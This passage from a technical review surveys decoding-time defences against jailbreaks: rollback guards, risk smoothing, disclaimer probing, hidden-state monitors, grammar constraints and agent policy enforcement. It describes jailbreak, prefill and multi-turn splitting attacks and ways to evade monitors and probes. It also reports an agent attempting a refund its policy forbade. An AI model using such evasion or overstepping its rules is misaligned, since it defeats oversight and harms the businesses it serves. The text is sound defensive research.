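An average wait of 57 tokens means 0.43 extra attempts per reply. Most users would wait for only the first 40 tokens, but a reply that needed all five extra attempts would mean a wait of 240. The average also leaves out the time the guard takes to run, and the guard has 13 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the model it supervises.

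Waiting longer can make the replies safer, depending on how the system uses the time. When the system made more attempts with a small buffer, the share of harmful replies levelled off at around 4.5%. A larger buffer with one attempt reduced it to about 1%, at an average wait of 120 tokens. The larger buffer lets the guard judge more text before the user sees any of it, and lets the program go back further.

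These safety figures have a serious weakness. The same HarmBench classifier triggers the rollbacks and grades the finished replies, so harm it fails to recognise never counts. The remaining 4.53% are replies it still labelled unsafe after the loop finished. Hu and colleagues also tested no jailbreaks.

### How far to go back

Plain resampling helped little because the model often wrote something similar again. Suppose the jailbroken model from the earlier examples has begun with "Sure", after which 5% of replies end safely, and the guard makes no mistakes. If the program keeps "Sure" and rewrites the rest, all five attempts fail 77% of the time. If it also erases "Sure", each attempt has a 24% chance of ending safely, and all five fail 26% of the time.

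CARE always goes back by the length of the buffer, wherever the harmful text began. When asked how to find out where a girl lives, the model triggered the guard three times in one reply because each new version returned to social media and mutual friends. CARE may also end the constraint too soon. A variant that kept contrastive decoding on for the rest of the reply after the first alarm, with no further checks, lowered the harmful share from 4.57% to 3.54% at α = 1, though quality fell from 49.63 to 45.41.

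*RBCBF*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses both problems. It treats a harmful passage as the result of risk that built up over the preceding text. The program rolls back to a point where that build-up was decisive, which may be well before the words that triggered the alarm. It then uses barrier control to correct the next-token distribution under several rules at once.

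Barrier control comes from engineering, where it keeps a machine such as a robot within safe limits. A function h measures the safety margin, which is positive as long as the system is safe. *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty* (2022) gives a version for systems with random disturbances. Without the randomness, the condition at each step is

h(next state) ≥ α(h(current state))

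where α is now a function whose value is smaller than its input. If α(h) = 0.8h, a margin of 1 can shrink to 0.8 after one step and 0.64 after two, but it can never reach zero. A fixed threshold would allow the margin to drop from 1 to just above the limit in a single step. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, applied such a filter to the tokens a language model predicts, with an evaluation model supplying the margin. Their filter needs no retraining of the language model.

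A barrier slows a reply's movement towards harm but helps little if every likely continuation is already dangerous, so it makes sense to combine it with a well-chosen rollback point. In jailbreak-style tests, *RBCBF* reports fewer harmful replies than earlier rollback methods, and violations recur much less often after a correction. The method still depends on its risk estimate to choose where to restart and which tokens to favour.

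### Writing several replies at once

Instead of going back, a program can write several replies in parallel and drop those that turn harmful. Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, do this with four branches. Their method, SEAT, uses the reward model that Qiu and colleagues built to rate every possible next token in one pass. At each step, SEAT considers only the most likely tokens, enough to cover 80% of the probability, and adds up the risk:

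U = Σ p(v) · (1 − s(v))

Here s(v) is the token's safety score, between 0 and 1. Because a single word can look alarming in a harmless sentence, SEAT smooths the risk along each branch:

new R = 0.8 · old R + 0.2 · U

In an answer about how to "kill" a Linux process, U might jump from 0.1 to 0.9 for one token, but R would rise only to about 0.2. If a jailbreak keeps U at 0.7, R reaches 0.47 after five tokens and 0.62 after ten.

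The program turns R into a safety score for each branch. Most of the score comes from the branch's own risk, and the rest from how the branch compares with the other three. SEAT refuses once all four scores are below 0.75, and otherwise returns the branch with the highest final score. In the published pseudocode, every branch takes its safest candidate token, which would make all four identical, but in the text the branches sample their tokens.

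Tan and colleagues tested SEAT against four jailbreak methods and on two sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

| Model and defence | GCG | PAIR | DeepInception | AutoDAN | Refused on XSTest | Refused on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, SEAT | 2% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 3% | 9% |
| Vicuna-7B, SafeDecoding | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B, SEAT | 2% | 8% | 6% | 2% | 10% | 26% |
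| Llama-2-7B, SafeDecoding | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 82% | 100% |

SEAT stops about as many attacks as SafeDecoding with far fewer needless refusals. The size of that advantage is uncertain because Tan and colleagues counted refusals by matching keywords, and their 82% refusal rate for SafeDecoding on XSTest is nearly three times the 28.4% that Wang, Zhu and Cheng measured for the same model. A version of Llama Guard judged whether attacks succeeded, and SEAT's reward model derives from the same family, so both may miss the same kinds of harm. But a separate language model also rated the replies and gave SEAT average harm scores of 1 to 1.6 out of 5.

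The smoothing helps. Tan and colleagues compared 200 harmful prompts with 200 harmless ones and found that the harmless prompts had the higher risk at 37% of steps before smoothing and 10% after it. Without the comparison between branches, refusals on XSTest rose from 3% to 41%. Part of that increase may come from a stricter threshold, because the comparison always adds to the safest branch's score.

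Tan and colleagues also prove that smoothing gives a better limit on attack success for a given rate of false alarms, but the proof doesn't give a useful limit at SEAT's own settings. It guarantees a false alarm rate below 5% only if the threshold is at least 0.82 above the average risk of harmless prompts. They measured that average at 0.43, so the threshold would have to be at least 1.25, and R can't exceed 1.

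On a mix of 70% ordinary, 20% harmless but risky-looking and 10% harmful prompts, SEAT took 29.2 seconds per request, compared with 23.3 for greedy decoding. It was slightly faster than greedy decoding on harmful prompts, presumably because a refusal ends the reply early.

Like Qiu and colleagues' search, SEAT can miss a refusal that a jailbreak has made unlikely. In the two-token example, the jailbroken model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8, which fills the 80% quota by itself. None of the four branches can then begin with "Sorry", so SEAT can refuse only later in the reply.

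### Testing whether a disclaimer would fit

A separate guard is a second model that the developer must run and update. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, instead take their warning signal from the main model. They noticed that jailbroken models sometimes end a harmful answer with a warning that the advice is illegal. They infer that the model still detects the harm while writing, but that its tendency to continue the text fluently is stronger.

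SafeProbing measures this by pausing generation at a random 20% of the tokens and adding "Note that this is" to a copy of the text. It then computes the probability that the model would continue with "illegal and unethical". If the average log loss of those words is below 2, which corresponds to a typical probability of more than 13.5% per token, the program stops the reply and returns a fixed refusal. In the main version, a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model does the probing and the original writes the reply.

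The timing of the check matters. In one example, a jailbroken model wrote a guide to identity theft. The disclaimer's typical probability per token was about 1% after the introduction, between 79% and 93% among the instructions, and 0.5% after a closing paragraph on how to protect people, so a check at the end would have missed the harm. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated jailbreak method, checking Qwen2.5-7B only at the end lowered attack success from 73.3% to 71.2%. Checking at 5% of the tokens lowered it to 6.9%, and checking at 20% lowered it to 4.0%.

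Checking fewer tokens slows generation less but can miss short harmful passages. If the harmful part is ten tokens long, checking 5% of tokens misses it entirely about 60% of the time, compared with 11% when checking 20%. Generation was 1.12 times slower at the 5% rate and 1.48 times slower at the 20% rate.

SafeProbing cut the average success rate of seven kinds of jailbreak from 69.0% to 4.9% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 87.7% to 1.8% on Mistral-7B, as judged by Llama Guard 3. It wrongly stopped 18 of the harmless XSTest prompts on Qwen and 11 on Mistral. The signal does not depend on the fine-tuning, since with the same threshold, three of the attacks succeeded on average 9.7% of the time against the unmodified Qwen model and 6.9% against the fine-tuned copy.

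Results were weaker on some other models. DRA, a jailbreak that disguises the request and has the model reconstruct it, still succeeded 25% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, 31% on Qwen3-8B and 39% on GLM-4-9B. The identity theft example also suggests an attack. If reassuring sentences make the disclaimer less likely, an attacker could try to get the model to scatter them among the instructions. Zhao and colleagues did not test this or any other attack aimed at the probe.

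### Following the hidden states

*TrajGuard* monitors the main model's hidden states as it replies. Its premise is that a jailbreak can disguise a request more easily than the answer, which has to spell out the harmful steps. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the hidden states often lie among those of harmless prompts, but they drift towards those of openly malicious prompts as the reply goes on. The drift began almost at once on Vicuna-7B, but only after more than 37 tokens on Llama-2-7B.

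To set up the monitor, the developer runs 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions through the model and records the average and spread of each group's hidden states in eight layers. As the model replies, the program measures how far the current state is from each group, in units of that group's spread. The risk score is the distance from the harmless group minus the distance from the malicious group, so it is positive when the state is closer to the malicious group. The program smooths the score over recent tokens and raises an alarm if it stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row. The developer sets the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of scores from harmless text.

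An alarm only pauses the reply. The main model then receives the request and the unfinished answer, with instructions to label the answer safe or unsafe. An "unsafe" label ends generation, while a "safe" label resets the score to zero and lets the reply continue. This second stage keeps many false alarms from ending replies. Without it, the rate of wrongly stopped replies to harmless prompts rose by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the full system in the same test.

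With TrajGuard, average success across twelve attacks fell from 52% to 2% on Llama-2-7B, from 57% to 4% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 75% to 10% on Mistral-7B, and from 75% to 5% on Vicuna-7B. These rates count only replies that GPT-4o gave the worst possible rating, so they leave out less blatant harm. The comparison with other defences is also uneven, because the guard model Qwen3Guard saw only the prompts. It still held the averages to between 7% and 9%, which is better than TrajGuard on Mistral.

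DeepInception and attacks that write the request in cipher were the hardest to stop. On Vicuna, DeepInception succeeded 16% of the time. When a version of Qwen3Guard trained on similar attacks replaced the main model as the judge, its success rate fell to zero. The hidden states must therefore have triggered the check in those cases, but the jailbroken model had wrongly labelled its own answers safe.

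TrajGuard typically stopped a reply after 18 to 33 tokens, but needed about 86 for DeepInception attacks. A 40-token buffer like CARE's would hide the shorter replies from the user, but would release part of a DeepInception reply before TrajGuard stopped it. The tests also limited replies to 128 tokens, so they provide little evidence about replies that turn harmful later.

The next table puts the warning signals side by side. The attacks, judges and models differ, so small differences in the rates mean nothing.

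| Method | Warning signal | Harmful replies | Over-refusal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE, Qwen2.5-7B | Separate guard model | 12.3% to 4.5%, without jailbreaks | Not measured | 57 tokens on average |
| SEAT, Vicuna-7B | Smoothed token scores | 2% over four attacks | 3% on XSTest | 25% more time on mixed requests |
| SafeProbing, Qwen2.5-7B | Probability of a disclaimer | 69% to 4.9% over seven attacks | 18 XSTest prompts | 48% more time |
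| TrajGuard, Vicuna-7B | Hidden states, then a judge | 75% to 5% over twelve attacks | 1.5 points above a 37% baseline on XSTest | 5.2 milliseconds per token |

### Harm that the checks miss

The program goes back only when a guard flags the text, and current guards miss a substantial share of harmful text. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) tested three systems that check replies as they stream, on 813 unsafe replies, with thresholds set to allow 5% false alarms. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a dedicated guard, caught 84.7%. A method that uses less compute by reusing the main model's computation caught 83.6%, and another probe caught 71.8%. The median delay was five to seven tokens, so a short buffer is enough for most of the harm that a guard recognises. Neither a longer buffer nor more attempts would help with the 15% or more that the guards missed.

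Making the guard stricter is not an easy fix. *FreoStream* (2026) finds that streaming guards often block harmless text on sensitive subjects and become less reliable under jailbreaks. Part of the difficulty is that training labels for whole replies do not show where the harm begins, which a guard needs to learn if it is to stop the reply in time (*ADTGuard*, 2026).

Some replies become harmful only gradually. For example, a reply could list common types of lock, then the tools that locksmiths use, then the hours when most houses are empty. Each part is innocent, but together they form a plan for a burglary. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that checks on single tokens become unstable when evidence of harm builds up this way, so it checks whole sentences instead. It catches 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences, with a false-alarm rate of 7.4%.

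CARE's guard reads the entire reply, but the program can erase only the last 40 tokens. Even if the guard detects the plan as soon as it is complete, the user has already seen the earlier parts about the locks and the tools. Hiding the reply until it is complete would solve this, but the user would have to wait for all of it, as with an ordinary output filter.

None of these four methods has been tested against an attacker who knows how it works. Hu and colleagues concede that an attack that fools the guard also defeats the loop. Tan and colleagues tested only single requests, not conversations, and say that attackers may learn to exploit fixed thresholds. *TrajGuard* acknowledges that someone with full access to the model could search for a prompt that keeps the hidden states in the harmless region, as attackers have already done against related defences.

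## Hard rules on the form of the output

Grammar constraints use an ordinary program to block every token that would break a required format. The program can check the format exactly, whereas the scores and guards that steer or erase a reply estimate whether text is harmful, and an attacker can exploit their mistakes.

### Which tokens the format allows

Suppose an assistant controls the doors of a house by writing tool calls, which are short commands that another program carries out. A valid call is "lock" or "status" followed by a door number from 1 to 3 in brackets, as in "lock(3)". A grammar is a set of rules like these that defines which texts are valid.

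Before each token, a program called a parser reads the text so far and works out which tokens could still lead to a complete valid call. The decoder then masks all other tokens, removing them and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that this works with any sampling method.

A model asked to lock the back door might begin with "Sure" 50% of the time, "lock" 40% and "status" 10%. Masking removes "Sure" and raises "lock" to 80% and "status" to 20%. After "lock", only a bracket is valid, so it gets a probability of 100% even if the model had assigned a much higher probability to something else.

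Tokens make parsing harder because they don't line up with the grammar's basic symbols. For example, the vocabulary may contain "lock(" or "3)" as single tokens. Checking the whole vocabulary from scratch at every step would be slow. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) analyses the vocabulary and the grammar's basic symbols together in advance, so the decoder can find the valid tokens quickly.

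The guarantee holds for every prompt. No jailbreak can make this assistant write "unlock(3)", because the grammar does not allow that call. A length limit might cut a call off before the closing bracket, but every call the model completes follows the grammar.

The guarantee covers only the form of the output. "lock(2)" is a valid call even if the user asked to lock door 3, and "lock(3)" is valid even if someone without a key is standing outside.

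### How masking distorts the output

Masking also changes how often the model gives each valid reply. For example, a valid reply might start with either token A or token B, but the model might rarely produce a valid ending after A.

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Share under masking | Share under true conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1% | 90% | 9% |
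| B | 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 91% |

True conditioning means drawing complete replies from the unmasked model and keeping only the valid ones. The model writes a valid reply starting with A with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and one starting with B with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so A starts 0.009/0.099, or about 9%, of valid replies. Masking picks A 90% of the time because it checks only that a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to write it. After A, masking forces the model to produce a valid ending, which it would otherwise write 1% of the time.

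The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that a reply continuing from it will end up valid, then rescales the results. This chance is the value function again, with "valid" in place of "safe", and it is just as hard to compute.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits, all equally likely under the model. The grammar allows any string that starts with 1, but the only string it allows that starts with 0 is "00000". That leaves 17 valid strings, so "00000" should appear one time in 17, but under masking it appears half the time.

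The distortion can produce text that obeys a rule but defeats its purpose. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) had Mistral-7B write short texts without a given vowel. With masking, the model often began a word that needed the banned letter and then had to finish it some other way. It wrote "unches" for "inches", dropped letters, and used Cyrillic characters that look like the banned ones. A mask that blocks dangerous words could presumably fail in the same way, with the model misspelling the word and continuing.

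### Conditioning on the whole reply

Rejection sampling avoids distortion by drawing complete replies until one is valid. It samples exactly from the model's distribution over valid replies, and takes about ten tries in the A and B example. But if every token has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, a 500-token reply needs about 150 tries.

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, looked for a faster method. Their target is g, the original model's distribution conditioned on obeying the rule. Of all the distributions that always obey the rule, g is the closest to the original model by KL divergence. Einbinder and colleagues' filter has the same property for a single token.

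Kim and colleagues prove that training alone can't always reach this target. The proof assumes, as most computer scientists do, that some puzzles are hard to solve even though their solutions are quick to check. They construct a model that writes a puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a rule that accepts only correct solutions. Under g, every text therefore contains a solvable puzzle. If a fast next-token model matched g, anyone could quickly test whether a puzzle is solvable by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens and checking whether the result is above zero.

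Their method, GUARD, combines training with rejection sampling. It first trains a copy of the model, a, to approximate g, then draws replies from the copy until one obeys the rule. If g′ is the distribution of the accepted replies, then

KL(g ‖ a) = KL(g ‖ g′) + log₂(1 / acceptance rate)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so training that lowers the left side limits both the distortion and the number of tries. For example, if KL(g ‖ a) is 2 bits, the accepted replies are at most 2 bits from the ideal and at least a quarter of draws succeed.

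In one test, Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens of text containing the word "amazing". The original model did this in about 0.23% of tries, and the trained copy in 42%. In another test, GPT-2 had to write a very cheerful last sentence for a story with a gloomy opening, and the acceptance rate rose from 0.5% to 31%.

Instructing the model to include "amazing" also raised the acceptance rate, without any training. But the word then clustered near the start of the text, and the samples were more alike. They scored 0.156 on a measure of shared five-word sequences, compared with 0.040 with GUARD and 0.032 under true conditioning. GUARD uses such an instruction only to give its training a better start.

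The main drawback is training, which took 800,000 samples for the first rule and 1.5 million for the second. A new rule needs a new training run. The method also checks only complete replies, so the user sees nothing until one passes.

Kim and colleagues suggest using GUARD against jailbreaks but did not test this. The rule would have to be a safety classifier, which would have the same blind spots as any guard model. A jailbreak might also make safe replies so rare that GUARD would take a very long time to find one.

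### Going back after an error

Approximately Aligned Decoding needs no training. It generates text normally until the text breaks the rule. It then removes the faulty text from the model's distribution, which lowers the probability of the tokens that led to it. Starting from the first token, it compares each token's new probability with its old one. If the probability has fallen, it keeps the token with a chance equal to the new probability divided by the old one. Otherwise, it always keeps the token. At the first token it rejects, it picks a replacement and continues from there.

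In the A and B example, suppose that all the invalid endings after A are the same text. Removing that text reduces A's weight from 0.9 to 0.009, while B keeps 0.1. A's share falls from 90% to about 8%, so the program keeps A only 9% of the time and otherwise goes back and starts with B. About 9% of the replies then start with A, which is very close to the correct share of about 8%.

The correction is weaker when there are many different errors. If A had 99 equally likely invalid endings, removing one would hardly change A's share. The program would usually keep A and try another ending, so about 75% of replies would still start with A.

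Melcer and colleagues' method made a partial correction of this kind in a simulation with three-letter strings, where eight of the nine strings starting with A were errors. The output's KL divergence from the ideal was 0.38 nats with masking and 0.15 with their method.

On the missing-vowel task, human raters gave the newer method 4.52 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.56 for masking and 4.68 for text written without any rule. The newer method called the model 4.2 times for every token it kept. ASAp, an earlier method that restarts from the beginning after each error, needed 321 calls per token and usually reached the 2,000-call limit after writing only a few words.

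The difference is smaller when errors are rare. Melcer and colleagues also had the coding model StarCoder2-15B write Python programs under a rule against calling functions that don't exist. The table covers the 233 tasks on which the methods produced different programs.

| Method | Programs that passed on the first try | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 21.4% | none |
| Masking | 22.1% | 0.5% |
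| Approximately Aligned Decoding | 25.9% | 8% |
| ASAp | 26.1% | 56% |

Masking prevented many of the invented functions but hardly improved the programs. Going back further let the model rewrite the line of code that had made such a function necessary.

### Blocking invalid calls and invented packages

Hard rules protect best when a complete list defines what is valid. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) applies them to code that sends requests to online services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Each service publishes a specification of its addresses, request types and arguments. The paper's program translates the specification into a pattern that the model's code has to match.

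This reduced illegal addresses, request types and arguments to zero. On 395 test tasks, it also raised the share of fully correct requests by an average of 209% or 143%, depending on how much of the request the prompt already contained. These are relative gains from a low starting point, and a legal request can still be wrong. Adding the relevant documentation to the prompt brought the average gains to 332% and 111%, but several models then did worse than with no help.

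Package names are a clearer security case. Coding models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. They tend to invent the same names repeatedly, so an attacker can register one of those names and fill the package with malicious code. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 16 models in which 19.7% of the recommended packages were invented.

PackMonitor checks the reply for an installation command and masks tokens only while the model is writing the package name. At each step it allows only tokens that can still lead to a name on an approved list. The Python registry alone has over 700,000 names, so PackMonitor converts the list into a lookup structure once and stores it. The share of invented packages fell to zero in all five models tested, down from 11.6% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Replies took 0.05 to 0.3 seconds longer, and scores on the programming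 test HumanEval did not fall.

The protection depends on which names are on the list. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, a fresh copy of the public registry will contain it, and the mask will allow it. A human-vetted list avoids this but omits more of the packages programmers legitimately want.

### Safety rules for programs

*AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) enforces three safety rules that depend on what a C program does. The program must not divide by zero, use a variable before giving it a value, or follow a pointer (a stored memory address) that may be empty. For example, the model may write "16 / num" only if the earlier code ensures that "num" isn't zero.

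AGDecode turns the unfinished program and the rules into logical formulas. A solver, software that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold, then looks for a way to complete the program within the rules.

The solver is often too slow. In tests with CodeLlama-13B, 22% to 25% of checks reached the five-second limit. The decoder let those tokens through, leaving a later check to confirm them. If that check failed, the decoder could not go back and repair the mistake. Even successful checks typically took one to two seconds, so Maghera and colleagues recommend checking whole statements instead of single tokens. They also left out a full model of the computer's memory, so their rules do not make a C program memory-safe in general.

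Other properties can't be judged from partial output. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) gives the example of a program that accepts text from an untrusted user. If the code so far hasn't removed malicious commands from that text, a later line still might, so a mask has no basis for blocking the next token.

### Safety rules for agents

Tool calls are easier to check than programs because they are short and the developer knows exactly what each tool does. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that also enforces the order of calls. Under one of its rules, a shop's customer service agent may open an order only after identifying the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer.

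As the model writes a tool call, Agent-C makes the call follow a grammar and checks that each argument has the right type. It looks up facts in the database, such as who owns an order in a shop, then adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls. A solver determines whether the extended record can still satisfy all the rules. If it can't, Agent-C deletes the call before it runs and the model writes another. After a set number of failures, Agent-C records an error, which appears in the model's input at its next step.

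Kamath and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for a shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). For each business, they added 17 tasks in which the customer tried to get something the policy forbids. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that the agent completed within the policy, and the percentage of forbidden goals that the malicious customers achieved.

| Model and setting | Completed, no rules | Completed, Agent-C | Forbidden goals, no rules | Forbidden goals, Agent-C |
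|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 25.5% | 53.3% | 13.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3% | 35.8% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 76.5% | 80.5% | 29.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% | 43.5% | 11.8% | 0% |

One malicious customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, the model refused and passed the case to a human.

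The zeros are strong evidence because they follow from how the system works. A persuasive customer can change what the model is likely to write, but not who owns an order in the database. Agent-C also scored 100% for following the policy in every test, but this is weaker evidence because the score measures compliance with the same rules that the program enforces.

Agent-C's gains on ordinary tasks come partly from the scoring, which counts a task as completed only if the agent broke no rules. Without Agent-C, Qwen3-32B broke at least one rule in over 60% of tasks. With the same model, AgentSpec, a simpler system that rejects calls by fixed rules, completed 37.4% of the shop tasks, far fewer than Agent-C, but 38.7% of the airline tasks, slightly more than Agent-C.

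Agent-C took 44% longer per ordinary task than an agent without rules. It can't mask tokens for closed models such as Claude, because their providers don't reveal the full next-token distribution. Instead, it checks each finished tool call and asks the model again if the call breaks a rule. This gives the same guarantee, but when Kamath and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B this way, it used more tokens and completed fewer tasks than with masking.

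Someone also has to write the formal rules, although Qwen3-8B did as well with rules that Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated from the shop's written policy as it did with handwritten ones. If a translation left out a rule, the solver would allow calls that break it. The rules cover only tool calls, so the agent could still tell a customer something false.

### A harmless answer inside the format

An agent under Agent-C can still refuse, because it can always answer in ordinary text instead of making a call. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, found that a required format can prevent a model from refusing, and that attack success then rose by more than 30 percentage points on average across ten models.

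A developer who writes the format can build a refusal into it. The grammar for the door assistant could include a third call, "decline()". But some services let users set the format, so the model must also be able to give a safe answer in whatever format the user sets.

Zhang and colleagues propose a training method, CodeShield, that provides one for code. It teaches the model to rank three kinds of response to a malicious request:

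refusal in words > harmless code > harmful code

The harmless code is an ordinary program unrelated to the request. The model should refuse when it can answer in words. If it can produce only code, refusal is no longer possible and harmless code ranks first.

The order of the two lower-ranked responses matters because masking rescales the probabilities of the responses that remain. Suppose each kind of response is a single option, and the trained model refuses 98% of the time, writes harmless code 1.9% of the time and writes harmful code 0.1% of the time. If the format excludes the refusal, harmless code rises to 95% and harmful code to 5%. If the two lower figures were swapped, the model would look equally safe in ordinary conversation, but 95% of its code would be harmful.

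The training data contains 2,000 malicious requests. For each one, Zhang and colleagues took a refusal, a harmful program written by the model and five harmless programs drawn at random from a public collection. They used direct preference optimisation to train the model to rank the refusal above the harmless programs, and the harmless programs above the harmful one. Drawing the harmless programs at random keeps them varied, so that the safe behaviour doesn't depend on one stock answer. The training data also includes 40,000 ordinary coding tasks, which helped preserve the model's programming ability.

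The next table gives attack success rates averaged over two sets of malicious coding requests. Refusal training uses the same data and method as CodeShield but without the harmless programs.

| Model | Code only, original | Code only, refusal training | Code only, CodeShield | Free reply, original | Free reply, CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% | 28.4% | 2.1% |
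| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% | 71.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% | 54.5% | 4.8% |

Refusal training alone cut attack success on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 5.4% when the model could reply freely, but it barely helped when the model had to answer in code. The harmless programs therefore account for most of CodeShield's effect when the model has to use a required format. In another test, an attacker who knew about the defence adapted to it over several rounds and succeeded 4% to 13% of the time, depending on the model and the set of requests.

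A language model judged these replies, and people agreed with it on 87 of a sample of 100. That is accurate enough to establish a fall from 83% to 6%, but not a difference of a few points.

The effect on programming ability varied by model. On two standard tests, the average share of problems solved on the first try fell from 68.6% to 66.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, rose from 49.3% to 51.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and fell from 53.7% to 46.9% for Llama 3 8B. Llama's loss is larger than the "minor degradation" that Zhang and colleagues describe. Refusal training alone lowered Llama's score further, to 45.2%, so the harmless programs were probably not the cause.

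Neither test includes harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a security engineer asking for a tool to scan the company's own network. If the model had to answer in code and mistook such a request for a malicious one, the engineer would get an unrelated program with no explanation, so over-refusal would be harder to notice than in conversation.

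## Which attackers are stopped, by what they control

An attacker who sets the output format can do things that someone typing into a chat window can't. In general, a decoding rule stops an attacker only if it relies on something the attacker can't influence. A list of approved package names is safe from every prompt because no prompt can edit it. A guard model is less secure because the attacker writes part of its input.

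The table orders attackers roughly from least control to most. "Tested" means researchers measured the effect, "argued" means it follows from a proof or from the way the rule works, and "untested" means neither a measurement nor a strong argument exists.

| Attacker controls | Constraint | Effect on the attacker | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Mixing rules and checks during the reply | Most published jailbreaks fail | Tested on fixed attacks, untested on adaptive ones |
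| One prompt | Reference model that never sees the prompt | No prompt can raise the limit for a given off-topic text | Argued |
| Opening of the reply | SafeDecoding | Almost none | Tested |
| Opening of the reply | SSD | Most 20-token prefills fail | Tested |
| Many queries | Limit on max divergence | Risk grows at most in proportion to the number of queries | Argued |
| Many queries | Grammar constraint | Forbidden output never appears | Argued |
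| Long conversation | Any rule that judges each reply separately | Little, if every part looks harmless | Argued |
| Long conversation | Agent-C's rules on tool calls | Malicious customers reached no forbidden goal | Tested |
| Decoding settings | Removing tokens | No temperature brings a removed token back | Argued |
| Decoding settings | Reweighting tokens | A high temperature can undo part of the change | Argued |
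| Output format | Refusal built into the format | The model can still decline | Untested |
| Weights | Any decoding rule | None, because the attacker can leave it out | Argued |

### One prompt, one opening, many tries

Most tests of decoding rules assume an attacker who can send only a single prompt, which gives the least control. But the same prompt usually reaches the main model, the expert or reference model, and the guard, so a well-chosen one may work against all three. Emde and colleagues avoid this by hiding the prompt from the reference model, but that model then can't be used to check whether an answer fits the question.

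Attackers gain much more from controlling the opening of the reply. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tried 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models from six providers. They wrote five versions of each kind for each of 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about weapons of mass destruction. They counted a reply as a success only if two guard models both rated it seriously harmful.

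In tests on six large recent models, the best single kind of prefill succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on over 90% for four others. An attacker who could try all 115 prefills succeeded on nearly every request for most of the models, and on 75% for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family. Some reasoning models resisted generic prefills better, but prefills tailored to each model still worked.

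SSD stopped most 20-token prefills in tests where the attacker had only one prefill per request. Nobody has tested it against an attacker who can choose the best of 115 prefills.

An attacker can succeed without any prefill by repeating the same request. As a control, Struppek and colleagues sent each plain request 115 times, and DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. If a decoding rule lowered the chance of a harmful reply to 2% per try, an attacker who made 100 independent tries would still have an 87% chance of getting at least one. A published attack success rate of 2% usually means that two requests in 100 succeeded, which doesn't show whether the other 98 are nearly impossible or could succeed on the next attempt.

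Most decoding rules don't take earlier queries into account, so the service around the model has to limit the number of tries. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe one such measure. Since October 2026, a business that builds on Claude can identify which of its customers sent each request, and Anthropic can then restrict or ban that customer alone. This makes repeated attempts harder but doesn't prevent someone from opening several accounts.

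### Requests split over a conversation

An attacker can also split a harmful request into several harmless-looking questions. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy), an August 2026 audit of six defences that act on the user's input, included this attack. The tests used six downloadable models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

Only one of the six defences monitors whole conversations. After each turn it computes a score, ℓ, which is positive if the turn looks more like part of an attack than like ordinary conversation, and negative otherwise. It keeps a running total:

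new G = max(0, old G + ℓ)

The monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. In an invented example with a threshold of 3, an openly harmful request with a score of 4 triggers the alarm at once. Four polite questions with scores of −0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4 bring G to 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, so the monitor does not raise an alarm. In theory, no other rule with the same rate of false alarms detects a change faster in the worst case, but this holds only if the scores rise on average once an attack begins.

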